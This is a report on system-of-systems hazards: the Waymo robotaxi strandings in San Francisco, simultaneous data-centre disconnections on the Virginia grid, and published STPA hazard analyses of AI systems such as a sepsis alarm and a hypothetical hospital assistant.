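An analysis of a single Waymo car would probably have found nothing wrong with waiting for confirmation. The harm came from interactions between the cars and systems that other organizations run, including the traffic signals, the mobile network and the fire service. Engineers call this a system of systems. Its parts have separate owners and purposes, and each can work properly while the combination does not.

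Redmond (2007) argues in *A System of Systems Interface Hazard Analysis Technique* that ordinary hazard analysis can't cope with the size and complexity of systems of systems. Redmond models each system by its inputs, its outputs and the accidents it can cause. An analyst then joins the models into a network and follows a bad output from one system through the others until it hurts somebody. Redmond also lists kinds of hazard to look for, such as those caused by shared resources, by systems being close together, or by systems joining or leaving.

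In *Controlling interactions with other systems*, Javed, Muram and Punnekkat look for hazards at three levels. Analysts first set the boundary of the whole system and list possible losses and the people at risk. They then examine how the component systems interact, and finally look inside each one, using guide words from HAZOP such as "no", "more", "late" and "incorrect" to find what could go wrong. The paper's example is a quarry where driverless haulers depend on a wireless network and a central control system. A worker can also steer the haulers with a handheld unit, but only one at a time, which would be little help if the whole fleet stopped.

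Applied to San Francisco, part of the second level might look like this:

| Interaction | Guide word | Danger | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals and cars | No signal | Hundreds of cars meet dark junctions within a few hours | Tell the cars which area has lost power |
| Cars and assistants | More requests | Cars wait in junctions while the backlog grows | Limit the wait, then have the car pull over |
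| Mobile network and assistants | Late messages | Each request takes longer to answer | Use a second network; reduce the fleet early |
| One car and another | More stopped cars | A stopped car traps those behind it | Free the front car first; send others elsewhere |
| Fire service and Waymo | Late answer | A dispatcher waits on hold while a car blocks an engine | Give the hotline its own staff |
| City warnings and cars | No response | Cars enter the area around a fire | Send the warnings straight to the software |

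The hotline row is the easiest to miss. When a car is stuck and remote assistance is slow, firefighters' backup is to phone the company. Waymo told a city hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transport authority. The backup was therefore slow when people needed it.

The method takes a lot of work. Five systems form ten pairs, and applying four guide words in both directions gives 80 combinations, before anyone considers chains of three systems. A bigger difficulty is that no single owner can fill in the table. Waymo doesn't control how long a phone mast runs on batteries, and the city can't see where Waymo's cars stopped or for how long, because the company treats its detailed data as confidential. Somebody with authority over all the parties has to make them do the analysis together, much as a local government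 has to keep houses away from a chemical plant.

### What Waymo changed and what its critics wanted

Waymo told the CPUC that it had made two main changes. An internal alarm now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. At the city's hearing in March 2026, the company added that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it would not say how many people it had added. It also would not promise to feed the fire department's "avoid the area" messages into its software.

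These are reasonable fixes for the next blackout, and marking a region addresses the cause of the surge in requests. But both depend on traffic signals being dark, and neither changes what a car does while it waits for help.

Under the car industry's scale of automation, a level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" without human help. Smith wants a minimum standard for that condition, and says that a car which simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. Smith also thinks companies should manage a fleet as one system, since some robotaxis that evening were blocking others. Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications and overwhelmed assistants and recovery crews.

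Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case", because California loses power all the time. In the Cyprus Mail, Cummings called for federal rules on remote operations, including a backup for catastrophic failures, and Philip Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that companies could handle an earthquake. Both wanted extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. Of these proposals, the last addresses the hazard most directly, because it would have forced someone to review a rule written for a small fleet.

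The city similarly asked the state to require companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, test them in exercises with local agencies, and update them as the companies expand. The city also worries about future robotaxis without a steering wheel or pedals. *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) notes that firefighters could not drive such a car out of the way and would need a tow truck.

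### Would fewer human checks be safer?

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, disagreed with most critics. He told CBS News that less human interference would make the cars safer, and that they could have pulled over without a mobile connection. He argued that the jams could have cleared if the cars had been free to cross intersections without confirmation.

There are good reasons for this. A car that doesn't need an answer can't get stuck in a queue for one, and the 7,000 crossings suggest that the software usually coped. Human assistants also make mistakes. Senator Markey's office cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information.

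But cars send requests when the software is uncertain, so the junctions where they waited were probably harder than the ones they crossed. Crossing a busy junction on a wrong guess could kill someone, whereas waiting usually causes only a delay. It would help to know how often assistants told cars not to go at dark signals. If they almost never did, Waymo could drop the check with little added risk. As a compromise, a car that gets no answer within, say, 30 seconds could find a place to pull over. Waymo's own fix moves partway towards Riggs's position, since it reduces the requests but doesn't eliminate them.

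### What regulators did

The CPUC added questions about the blackout to a rule-making process it had already begun. Waymo replied that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that the process needed to address. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said it was writing rules to make remote drivers meet high standards of safety and responsiveness.

A 2024 California law had already given companies until 1 July 2026 to set up a hotline on which emergency workers could reach a person within 30 seconds. From 2028 the state will also fine robotaxis that obstruct emergency vehicles, according to TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026).

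Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced a bill that would cover where remote assistants work, their qualifications, transmission delays, and reporting. None of these provisions would require a company to have enough assistants for a blackout, though reporting might reveal that it had too few.

### The strandings of July and November 2026

Two later events tested whether Waymo had fixed more than its handling of dark traffic signals. On 4 July 2026, crowds driving to see fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge jammed the roads. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge. Waymo confirmed that some ran out of battery and had to be towed but did not say how many, according to SFist's *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (2026).

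At one junction, a line of Waymo cars stayed behind a disabled one instead of driving around it. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes human drivers slowly realising that they had to overtake the Waymos one by one. Smith had noticed the same problem of cars blocking cars in December. The head of the firefighters' union also described this chain reaction in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026).

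Waymo blamed extreme congestion and unplanned road closures. The jam certainly had other causes, since far more people came than the city expected, many in their own cars. The new alarm and the blackout marker had nothing to detect, because the signals were working. The support system that failed this time was the supply of charged batteries. The jam drained them and also kept the cars from reaching a charger. In a letter to the state that month, the mayor wrote that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough".

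The second test was a storm on 18 November. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that Waymo reduced its fleet in advance and kept in touch with emergency agencies, but that at least five cars still got stuck on flooded streets. One stopped in one of the few passable lanes of Oak Street, so other drivers had to go through deeper water. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) quotes a passenger whose call went to three specialists in turn, who took half an hour to move the car into the right-hand lane.

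An earlier fix may have contributed. In May, Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some drove into flooded roads in Texas, and it tightened their limits on driving in bad weather. Avoiding floodwater protects passengers, but a car that does so by stopping in the road blocks traffic much as a car waiting at a dark signal does.

Waymo's managers reacted better than in December. They suspended the service at about 11 am, less than an hour after passengers and bystanders filmed the first stranded cars, and far fewer cars seem to have got stuck. When forecasters predicted another storm the following week, Waymo stopped its Bay Area service at 4 am on 23 November, before the worst of the weather, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Taking the cars off the road is the most general of the company's fixes because it works whatever might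 confuse them, but it needs a forecast. In an earthquake, the cars would already be on the road when the signals went dark, and the assistants would get all the requests at once.

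## Data centres in Virginia: backup power that disturbs the grid

Data centres, which are buildings full of servers that run AI models, websites and other online services, have backup power to keep them running when the grid falters. In northern Virginia, which has a large cluster of them, many have switched to backup power at the same moment, and the sudden drop in demand has disturbed the grid. About 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand disappeared on 10 July 2024, and around 3,800 MW on 22 July 2026.

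The equipment that protects each data centre can harm the grid that all of them depend on. Operators kept the grid stable both times, but the second drop was more than twice as large as the first.

### Batteries, flywheels and a counter

When lightning or broken equipment causes a short circuit (a fault) on a power line, the voltage drops across the surrounding area. It recovers when protective devices disconnect the line, usually within a tenth of a second. Even that can be too long for a server, so data centres use an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which switches the servers to a battery as soon as the voltage dips. If the grid stays down, the battery powers the servers until a diesel generator starts.

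The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, describes the main UPS designs in its review of the 2024 event, *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Some data centres have large UPS units that each supply 2 to 5 MW, while others put a small one in every rack of servers. Both kinds normally return the servers to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. A rotary UPS stores energy in a flywheel instead of a battery and starts a diesel engine before the flywheel runs down. Staff usually have to switch it back to the grid by hand.

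Many data centres also count the dips. Typically, after three dips in one minute, the site moves to backup power and stays there until somebody reconnects it manually, presumably because repeated dips wear down the batteries and may be a sign that a longer failure is coming.

Ride-through is the ability of equipment to stay connected to the grid during a brief voltage disturbance. Data centre operators can use the term differently, to mean that the servers kept running during the disturbance, even if the building disconnected from the grid.

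### Six dips in 82 seconds

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor, a device that protects a line from surges, failed on a 230,000-volt line. Many faults clear by themselves, for example when a branch falls off a line, so utilities have equipment that automatically reconnects a line to find out whether the fault has gone. This is called reclosing. The utility had set the line to try three times at each end. But the arrestor had caused a permanent fault, so every attempt produced another dip. The timings below come from the clock times that NERC published:

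| Dip | Seconds after dip 1 | Length in milliseconds | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | The arrestor fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | Both ends of the line reconnect |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | End A reconnects |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | End B reconnects |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | End A reconnects |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | End B reconnects |

The voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal during the dips, but all six together lasted only about a third of a second. At dip 3, about 16 seconds after the first, some 1,260 MW of load disconnected from the grid and did not return for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to the counting rule, since the counters had reached three with 44 seconds left in the one-minute window. Rotary systems probably account for some of the other 240 MW, because a single dip is enough to disconnect them.

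With the same timings, a counter set to five dips in a minute would have avoided the loss by leaving the site on the grid, because no minute contained more than four dips. A setting of four would have moved the site to backup power at dip 4.

The utility could also have waited longer, delaying dips 3 to 6 by another 45 seconds, so that no minute contained three dips. The margin would have been less than half a second, though, and the line would have taken longer to return to service after an ordinary fault.

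### A rule that grid planners didn't know about

Every device worked as its designers intended. The protective relays disconnected the line each time, the reclosing equipment followed its settings, the UPS units kept the servers running, and the counters counted correctly. NERC found that the data centres' own controls, not the utility's equipment, had disconnected all 1,500 MW.

Shalin Savalia, an Amazon Web Services engineer writing in a personal capacity, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the fault lay in two protection schemes nobody had coordinated, not in any individual setting. Inside a data centre, switching to battery power costs almost nothing and a server failure can be very expensive, so cautious settings make sense. One site disconnecting would hardly affect the grid. But companies copied the same designs from campus to campus as the industry grew, so their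 buildings began to disconnect at the same time. Like the cables at Browns Ferry, the buildings looked independent but had something in common, in this case a setting.

The latent hazard was therefore that a large group of neighbouring sites used a rule that an ordinary reclosing sequence would activate. The failed arrestor triggered it, but any permanent fault nearby could have done the same.

This hazard was difficult for both data-centre designers and grid planners to see. A designer who drew the system boundary at the electricity meter would record a switch to backup power as a success. Grid planners treated the site as a quantity of demand, and they had prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations but not for such a large loss of demand.

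Their definitions also left it out. Under NERC's planning standard, customers should not lose supply in most routine faults. But according to NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert to grid organisations, lost supply in this sense does not include reductions that customers initiate. The data centres' reductions in 2024 therefore did not count as lost supply.

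An analyst who knew the counters' setting and the timing of the reclosing attempts could have found the hazard in a few minutes by comparing them. But the data-centre owners knew the setting and the utility knew the timing, and NERC learned about the counters by talking to the owners after the event. An interface analysis of the kind Redmond proposed for systems of systems might have revealed the hazard, because it examines what each system sends to its neighbours, and a data centre can send the grid a sudden drop in demand.

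### Why a loss of demand raises frequency and voltage

The generators in a North American power station turn in step with an alternating current of 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz (Hz). When demand suddenly falls, the turbines keep pushing as hard as before. The surplus energy makes the generators turn faster, so the frequency rises. At first it rises at a rate of

*f* × *P* / (2 × *E*)

where *f* is the frequency, *P* is the surplus power and *E* is the energy stored in all the spinning machines. Suppose that *E* is 1.5 million megawatt-seconds, a figure chosen for illustration. A surplus of 3,800 MW would then raise the frequency by 0.076 Hz per second until power stations reduced their output. In a grid with a tenth as much spinning machinery, it would rise ten times as fast.

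Virginia belongs to the Eastern Interconnection, a grid that covers most of eastern North America, so the 2024 event raised the frequency only to 60.047 Hz. It returned to normal in about four minutes. Texas has a smaller grid of its own. According to POWER Magazine, NERC reviewed 26 events that occurred there between January 2023 and September 2025 and found that cryptocurrency mines could drop between 17 and 95 percent of their demand within milliseconds of a routine fault.

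Voltage is a more local problem. Power lines lose voltage when they carry a heavy current, so utilities connect banks of capacitors to raise the voltage nearby. If a cluster of data centres suddenly stops drawing current, the lines lose less voltage but the capacitors keep raising it. In 2024 the voltage reached 107 percent of normal, and operators disconnected capacitors to bring it down.

### The disconnections of 2025 and 2026

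A second drop of about 1,500 MW occurred in the same area on 17 February 2025, according to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states. The American Public Power Association reports that NERC counted two data-centre disconnections above 1,000 MW during 2025 and many above 100 MW.

The largest event so far took place at 7:56 am on 22 July 2026. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, combines the preliminary findings of PJM and Dominion, the local utility. Loose bolts had apparently caused a metal sleeve on a 230,000-volt line to overheat, and a conductor pulled free. The resulting fault was again permanent, and the line again tried to reconnect:

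| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:56:09 | The line disconnects, reconnects at once and disconnects again |
| 7:56:25 | One end reconnects and disconnects |
| 7:56:30 | The other end does the same |
| 7:56:33 | First wave: 2,970 MW leaves |
| 7:57:25 and 7:57:30 | Each end makes its last attempt |
| 7:57:40 | Second wave: 1,099 MW leaves |

A third dip would have come about 16 seconds after the first, as in 2024. This timing suggests that counters were involved again, although PJM has so far attributed the event only to the data centres' "voltage ride-through performance".

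The second wave of disconnections was new. According to PJM, the voltage rose when the first group of data centres left the grid, and others then left because it was too high. The disturbance had therefore spread through the grid from one group of customers to another.

The second wave was 37 percent as large as the first. If each wave had triggered another 37 percent as large, the total would have approached 4,700 MW. If each wave had been as large as the one before, they would have continued until no sensitive sites remained. This is only a rough model, because the ratio depends on the voltage and on each site's settings. The process actually stopped after two waves. Capacitor banks disconnected automatically, and operators switched on reactors, which lower the voltage.

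The frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, and PJM brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, well inside the 30 NERC allows. The data centres returned within half an hour. One of them had also fed power back into the broken line three times, a danger to anyone nearby who assumed the line was dead.

### Why the totals differ

Published figures for the event range from about 3,000 to more than 4,000 MW. Most of them are correct measurements of different things:

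| Measurement | MW |
|---|---|
| First wave | 2,970 |
| Fall in demand across all of PJM | 3,779 |
| Fall in demand in Dominion's zone | 3,869 |
| Peak imbalance between generation and demand in PJM | 3,928 |
| Both waves added together | 4,069 |

*Large Load Risk*, an article by Henry from the reliability body for Texas, gives a figure of "roughly 3,000 MW", which is close to the size of the first wave. The headline of *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) gives 3.8 gigawatts (3,800 MW), which matches the fall across PJM. PJM has also used "nearly 3.9 GW" and "nearly 4,000 MW".

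PJM and Dominion presented these measurements without reconciling them. Demand elsewhere in PJM was probably rising at eight o'clock on a Wednesday morning, which would make the fall across the whole region look smaller than the fall in Dominion's zone. Some data centres from the first wave may have returned to the grid before the second, in which case adding the waves together would overstate how much demand was off the grid at any one moment.

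PJM's and Dominion's times for the second wave also differ. PJM's demand had already fallen by 3,779 MW at 7:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion's time for the wave. If PJM's time is right, the wave came before the line's last two attempts to reconnect, so those attempts cannot have caused it. If Dominion's time is right, the wave came ten seconds after the last attempt, and the extra dips may have contributed.

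### Modelling and recording what each site does

Planners simulate faults to find out whether the grid will survive them, so they need to know how each large customer will react. When NERC asked grid organisations about this in 2025, they could not model the behaviour of 25,504 MW of the 33,282 MW of operating data-centre demand, or 77 percent, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*. Felter explains in *Large Loads Continue to Reshape Power Grid Planning and Operations* that this was partly because they generally had no direct contact with the owners of large sites.

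NERC's May 2026 alert lists what planners should collect from each site: the UPS settings, the voltages at which equipment disconnects from the grid and reconnects, and how fast demand can rise or fall. Planners should also model the servers separately from the cooling equipment, because motors and electronics respond differently to a voltage dip.

With that information, planners can study a simultaneous disconnection. They would simulate a fault on one line, including the reclosing attempts, and calculate the depth of each voltage dip at every data centre. They would then apply each site's disconnection rule and add up the megawatts of load lost. Next, they would need to calculate the new, higher voltage and check whether it would cause more sites to disconnect, repeating this step until no more do. A study that stopped after the first round would have missed the second wave of disconnections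 in 2026.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, tells planners in its guidance what to assume when they don't know a site's settings. They should assume that the site will disconnect if the voltage falls below 75 percent for 20 milliseconds, and stay disconnected for the rest of the simulation. All six dips of 2024 were deeper and longer than that. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, and Savalia presents it as a reason for data centres to document what their equipment can do.

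The alert recommends two checks on the models. First, utilities should test a new site before it goes into service, if possible by raising and lowering the voltage by 10 percent while the servers are running. This helps find overly sensitive equipment, but a dip to 90 percent is much milder than one to 25 or 40 percent, and a single dip won't reveal a counter that triggers only after three.

Utilities should also install fault recorders at data centres, which record continuously at low resolution and switch to a much higher one when a disturbance begins. With synchronised clocks, they could have established the timing of the second wave. The recorders can't prevent a first event, but planners can use them to compare a site's real behaviour with its model after every small fault, before a large one happens.

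### Requiring sites to stay connected

Better models only help planners predict a disconnection. A ride-through requirement is meant to prevent it. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), written in September, sets out how long a site must stay connected at each voltage:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | None |
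| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | No limit |
| 80% to just under 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to just under 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

The longest dip in 2024 lasted 0.066 seconds, so a site that met this standard would have had to stay connected through all the dips. The highest voltage that day, 107 percent, is within the range where a site has to keep drawing power as usual.

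A site can still use its batteries. When the voltage falls below 50 percent, the draft lets the site cut its demand as much as it needs to, provided demand returns to at least 90 percent of the earlier level within two seconds after the voltage recovers. A battery UPS that switches back automatically could probably meet this requirement, perhaps after some adjustment, but a rotary system that someone has to switch back by hand could not.

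PJM also bars a site from disconnecting just because it has counted a certain number of dips. If the site's equipment needs such a counter, the site must be able to stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) describes a similar rule from Dominion, which requires some large customers to withstand at least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each.

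The 2024 event, with six dips in 82 seconds, would have fallen just within the limit. The exception for counters therefore covers one line with one permanent fault. If a storm damaged two lines at about the same time, a site could record more than six dips and disconnect from the grid while still complying with the rule. Banning counters altogether would be safer for the grid, but some older equipment might not be able to comply.

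Data centres also have to return to the grid gradually, because several thousand megawatts returning at once would lower the frequency and voltage. If the 3,800 MW of July 2026 had returned evenly over half an hour, demand would have risen by about 127 MW a minute. PJM plans to develop limits in early 2027 on how quickly sites can change their demand.

### Who can give the order

NERC could not require data centres to change their settings, because its standards applied to the companies that run the grid and not to these customers. Its May alert, issued at Level 3, the highest level, listed seven "essential actions", including the modelling, studies and recording. Grid organisations had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and report their progress by 3 August, but they faced no penalty for failing to carry out the actions. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the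 urgency to the speed of these drops, which happen within seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, made NERC's voluntary timetable mandatory on 16 July, six days before the largest disconnection. It ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards for computing sites by the end of 2026, and rules for deciding which sites must register with NERC and follow those standards. National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026) adds that a plan for further standards is due by 1 March 2027. The first set does not include minimum ride-through times, which PJM expects NERC to add in 2027.

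Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM both submitted proposals to FERC in November. In its filing of 16 November, PJM (2026) asked for ride-through requirements for computing sites of 50 MW or more to take effect on 16 January 2027, without waiting for the national standard. New sites would have to comply before they connect, and existing ones would have at least a year to comply.

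The registration threshold in NERC's draft rules rose from 20 MW in the spring to 50 MW by August. The higher threshold spares small companies a lot of work, but the hazard depends on how many sites behave alike rather than on the size of any one site. Thirty 49 MW sites with the same counter could together drop almost as much demand as was lost in the 2024 event.

### What the industry objects to

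In May, the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, responded to NERC's guidance by asking for rules that account for the essential role of data centres and the limits of their equipment, and that don't single out one industry. The request about equipment is reasonable, since a requirement that a UPS can't meet won't keep it connected. The objection to singling out one industry is weaker. NERC notes that cryptocurrency mines and oil and gas sites have caused similar events, which supports a rule based on behaviour. But the 2024 loss consisted entirely of data-centre demand, so any rule has to cover data centres.

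Savalia wants data centres to accept ride-through but says this will be difficult for some. Some sites need only a new setting, while others need new firmware or a redesign that takes years, and some existing equipment can't do it at all. Utilities would also have to publish their reclosing sequences so that data centres could coordinate their counters with them.

Savalia also disagrees with PJM about what went wrong. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres in the 2026 event were "too sensitive" to voltage and disconnected too early. Savalia attributes the 2024 event to two uncoordinated schemes, not to overly sensitive equipment. The 2024 timings support Savalia, since most of the demand that disconnected had stayed connected through two very deep dips. Bernabeu's description fits the second wave of 2026 better, if high voltage alone made those sites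 disconnect. PJM's draft covers both problems, with voltage limits for sensitive equipment and a separate rule for counters.

The electronics at wind and solar farms also used to disconnect during minor disturbances, and PJM adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for these farms in 2019. Savalia points out that mandatory standards followed, and expects the same for data centres.

Existing sites are the hardest part. Texas exempted many of those that were already running or had signed connection agreements by November 2025. PJM's proposal would cover its existing sites, which use around 10 gigawatts, but they would not have to comply until January 2028 at the earliest. Until then, another permanent fault in northern Virginia could again cause many of them to disconnect from the grid at once.

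## Published hazard analyses of AI systems and what they find

In Virginia, nobody had put the data centres' counters and the utility's reclosing sequence on one diagram. Leveson and Thomas's system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) relies on that kind of diagram. Researchers have begun to publish STPA studies of AI systems, including a sepsis alarm, an insulin pump and software agents. Many of the hazards they report lie outside the AI model, in the data that reaches it or in how people use its answers. The most direct test of the method comes from a fertiliser plant and did not involve AI.

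### The four steps of STPA

STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, gives commands ("control actions") and gets feedback about the results. It chooses its commands using a "process model", its current picture of whatever it controls. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, explains that accidents can happen when this picture is wrong, even if no part has failed. At Texas City, for example, the operator's display showed about 8 feet of liquid when the tower held 140.

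The analysis has four steps:

1. List the losses that matter and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe. The controller might not give it, might give it when it shouldn't, might give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or might continue it for too long or stop too soon.
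4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command, such as missing feedback or a wrong process model, and write requirements that prevent it.

A team can begin before anyone has designed the parts in detail, because the diagram shows roles and commands rather than components.

### A hospital assistant with old records

Suppose a hospital gives its doctors an AI assistant that answers questions about patients. The assistant searches an index, a copy of the records arranged for fast searching, rather than the live records. An update job adds new entries to the index at 2 am every night. The answers don't show how old the data is.

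At 9 pm on Monday, a nurse records that a patient has reacted badly to penicillin, but the update fails that night. At 8 am on Tuesday, a doctor who has never met the patient asks the assistant about allergies. The assistant replies that the record lists none, so the doctor prescribes penicillin.

The failed update is the trigger. The latent hazard is that doctors can't see how old the data is, which has been true since the hospital installed the assistant. The index can be up to 24 hours old even when every update works, and one failed update extends that to 48 hours. A doctor who asked at 11 pm on Monday would have got the same wrong answer even though nothing had failed.

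For the first step, the main loss is harm to a patient. The hazard is that a doctor treats a patient using outdated information without knowing that it is outdated. The second step produces a diagram, which also fits in a table:

| Controller | Command | What it controls | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Prescribe a drug | The patient's treatment | The patient's allergies and the age of that information |
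| Update job | Copy new entries | The index | Whether the index matches the live records |
| IT staff | Run or repair the job | The update job | Whether last night's update worked |
| Hospital managers | Decide what doctors may use the assistant for | How doctors use it | Reports of wrong or outdated answers |

The assistant belongs in the last column of the first row, because it supplies the doctor's feedback. The third step looks for unsafe versions of each command. Here are two of the four:

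| How it could be unsafe | Copying new entries | Prescribing a drug |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The index stays a day behind | The doctor withholds a drug because of an allergy that a specialist has since ruled out |
| Given when it shouldn't be | The job files an entry under the wrong patient | The patient is allergic to the drug |
| Wrong time | The job finishes after the morning ward round | The doctor prescribes before a new test result reaches the index |
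| Wrong duration | The job stops halfway through the patients | The doctor continues a drug that a colleague stopped last night |

The fourth step is to ask why a doctor would prescribe a drug to an allergic patient. The doctor assumes that the answer is current because the screen shows no sign that it isn't. The IT staff got an automatic email about the failed job but left it until the afternoon, because when they set up the job, only the billing office used the index. The ward has no instructions for days when the assistant is out of date.

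These scenarios lead to requirements that are fairly easy to meet. The assistant should show the time of the last successful update beside every answer, and it should take allergies and current drugs from the live record. A failed update should page someone who knows that doctors depend on the updates.

How much of this an analyst finds depends on the boundary:

| Inside the boundary | What the analyst is likely to find | Likely remedy |
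|---|---|---|
| The AI model | The assistant invents an allergy or overlooks one in the text it gets | Test its answers on a fixed set of records |
| The model and the index | An entry is missing from the index | Check that the index is complete |
| The model, the index and the update job | The index is a day or more old | Show the age of the data; raise an alarm when an update fails |
| All of these and the staff | Nobody acts on the alarm, or doctors have stopped opening the live record | Name someone to respond; plan for days without the assistant |

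An analyst who studied only the model would have approved it, since its output matched the index. Tests on a fixed set of records can't reveal the problem either, because those records never go out of date.

Methods other than STPA can also find this hazard. A failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) that lists the update job as a part would have a row for the job failing, but it would be less likely to find the 11 pm case, in which nothing fails. The boundary therefore matters at least as much as the method. Leveson's rule is to include what the designers can control, so the hospital should analyse everything in the last row. A company that sells the assistant to many hospitals may control only the model and the screen, but that is enough to display the age of the data.

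### PHASE, an adaptation of STPA for AI

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three real AI systems and used what they learned to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). One system predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in premature babies at a Dutch hospital. Another, under development in Canada, learns how much insulin an artificial pancreas should give each patient. The third is an image generator of the kind artists use to sketch scenes for a video.

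PHASE keeps the four steps but changes what goes into them. The losses it covers include loss of privacy, creativity and diversity, as well as injury and financial loss. It draws boundaries around the work of building and using a model, not around the model, because developers control the data and the design but have little control over what the model learns. The analysis of each of the three systems used three boundaries, with a separate control diagram for each boundary.

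The analysis of the sepsis alarm covered collecting the data, building the model and using it on the ward, and found 33 unsafe control actions across these three stages. One hazard in the data is that some measurements exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis and ordered them. A model that learns from those measurements may partly be detecting the doctor's suspicion, so it would be less useful for warning a doctor who suspects nothing.

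The alarm's place in the ward's diagram depends on hospital policy. It is feedback if doctors may ignore it, but a controller above them if the hospital requires them to act on it. The unsafe actions include an alarm that comes late, an alarm that never comes, and false alarms so frequent that staff stop paying attention.

The insulin system has no human in the loop. Rismani and colleagues list two hazards in its operation, too much insulin and too little, and 17 unsafe control actions that could lead to them. Possible causes include a faulty glucose sensor, a badly chosen goal in the algorithm's training, and a sensor that takes readings more or less often than the rest of the system is designed for. For the image generator, many of the causes were organisational. For example, a company might launch before its responsible-AI analyst has time to review the training data, or the people who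 train a model may have no contact with those who assembled the data years earlier.

Rismani and colleagues point out that an audit of the sepsis model alone could find its accuracy acceptable, while a doctor who trusts the alarm too much still makes a wrong diagnosis. This is the best argument for the wider boundary. They also describe a kind of scenario in which retraining, updates or wider use change what a system does faster than its safeguards adapt. They call this unique to AI, but other systems also change continually, though perhaps less often. Leveson describes a 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands, where everyone believed that a catalyst could not react with the liquid used to warm it. That had been true of the original catalyst, but its composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests.

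Rismani and colleagues acknowledge most of the guideline's limits. Three case studies can't represent all of AI, and none was an agent that carries out long tasks by itself. The analysis takes time and expertise. Its results depend on who does it, so Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts work separately and compare their lists. A diagram of commands and feedback also captures persuasion and shared decisions poorly.

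PHASE also tells analysts to choose a boundary partly according to how much information they have about each part. This is practical, since nobody can analyse a part they know nothing about, but it risks leaving out the parts that most need attention. Grid planners in Virginia, for example, knew very little about what happened behind a data centre's meter. It would be safer to include such parts inside the boundary and mark them as unknown. Even the sepsis study left nurses and parents out of its ward diagram for simplicity, although they were expected to be involved.

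The sepsis model ran in "shadow mode", making predictions that doctors didn't act on, and the insulin algorithm was still a research project, so neither medical system was in routine use. Rismani and colleagues checked the hazards they identified against published work and with experts, but had no accidents to compare them with.

Other evidence also suggests that analysts find more hazards when they draw a wider boundary, but that the analysis takes more work. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) presents DeepSTPA, which covers the development of a learning system and examines its machine-learning functions in finer detail. Ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA found, but DeepSTPA was more complex and took longer. The researchers were judging their own method, and they call the result unsurprising because a diagram with more commands produces more unsafe commands.

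### Clinics and software agents in 2025 and 2026

Radiotherapy closely resembles clinical AI because software can now change a treatment while the patient is on the table. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (December 2025) examines a treatment that uses equipment from several vendors. Staff scan the patient at the start of a session, and the clinic produces and delivers a new plan from that scan. The study cites an earlier report in which American medical physicists found that errors in radiotherapy came more often from workflow than from equipment or software.

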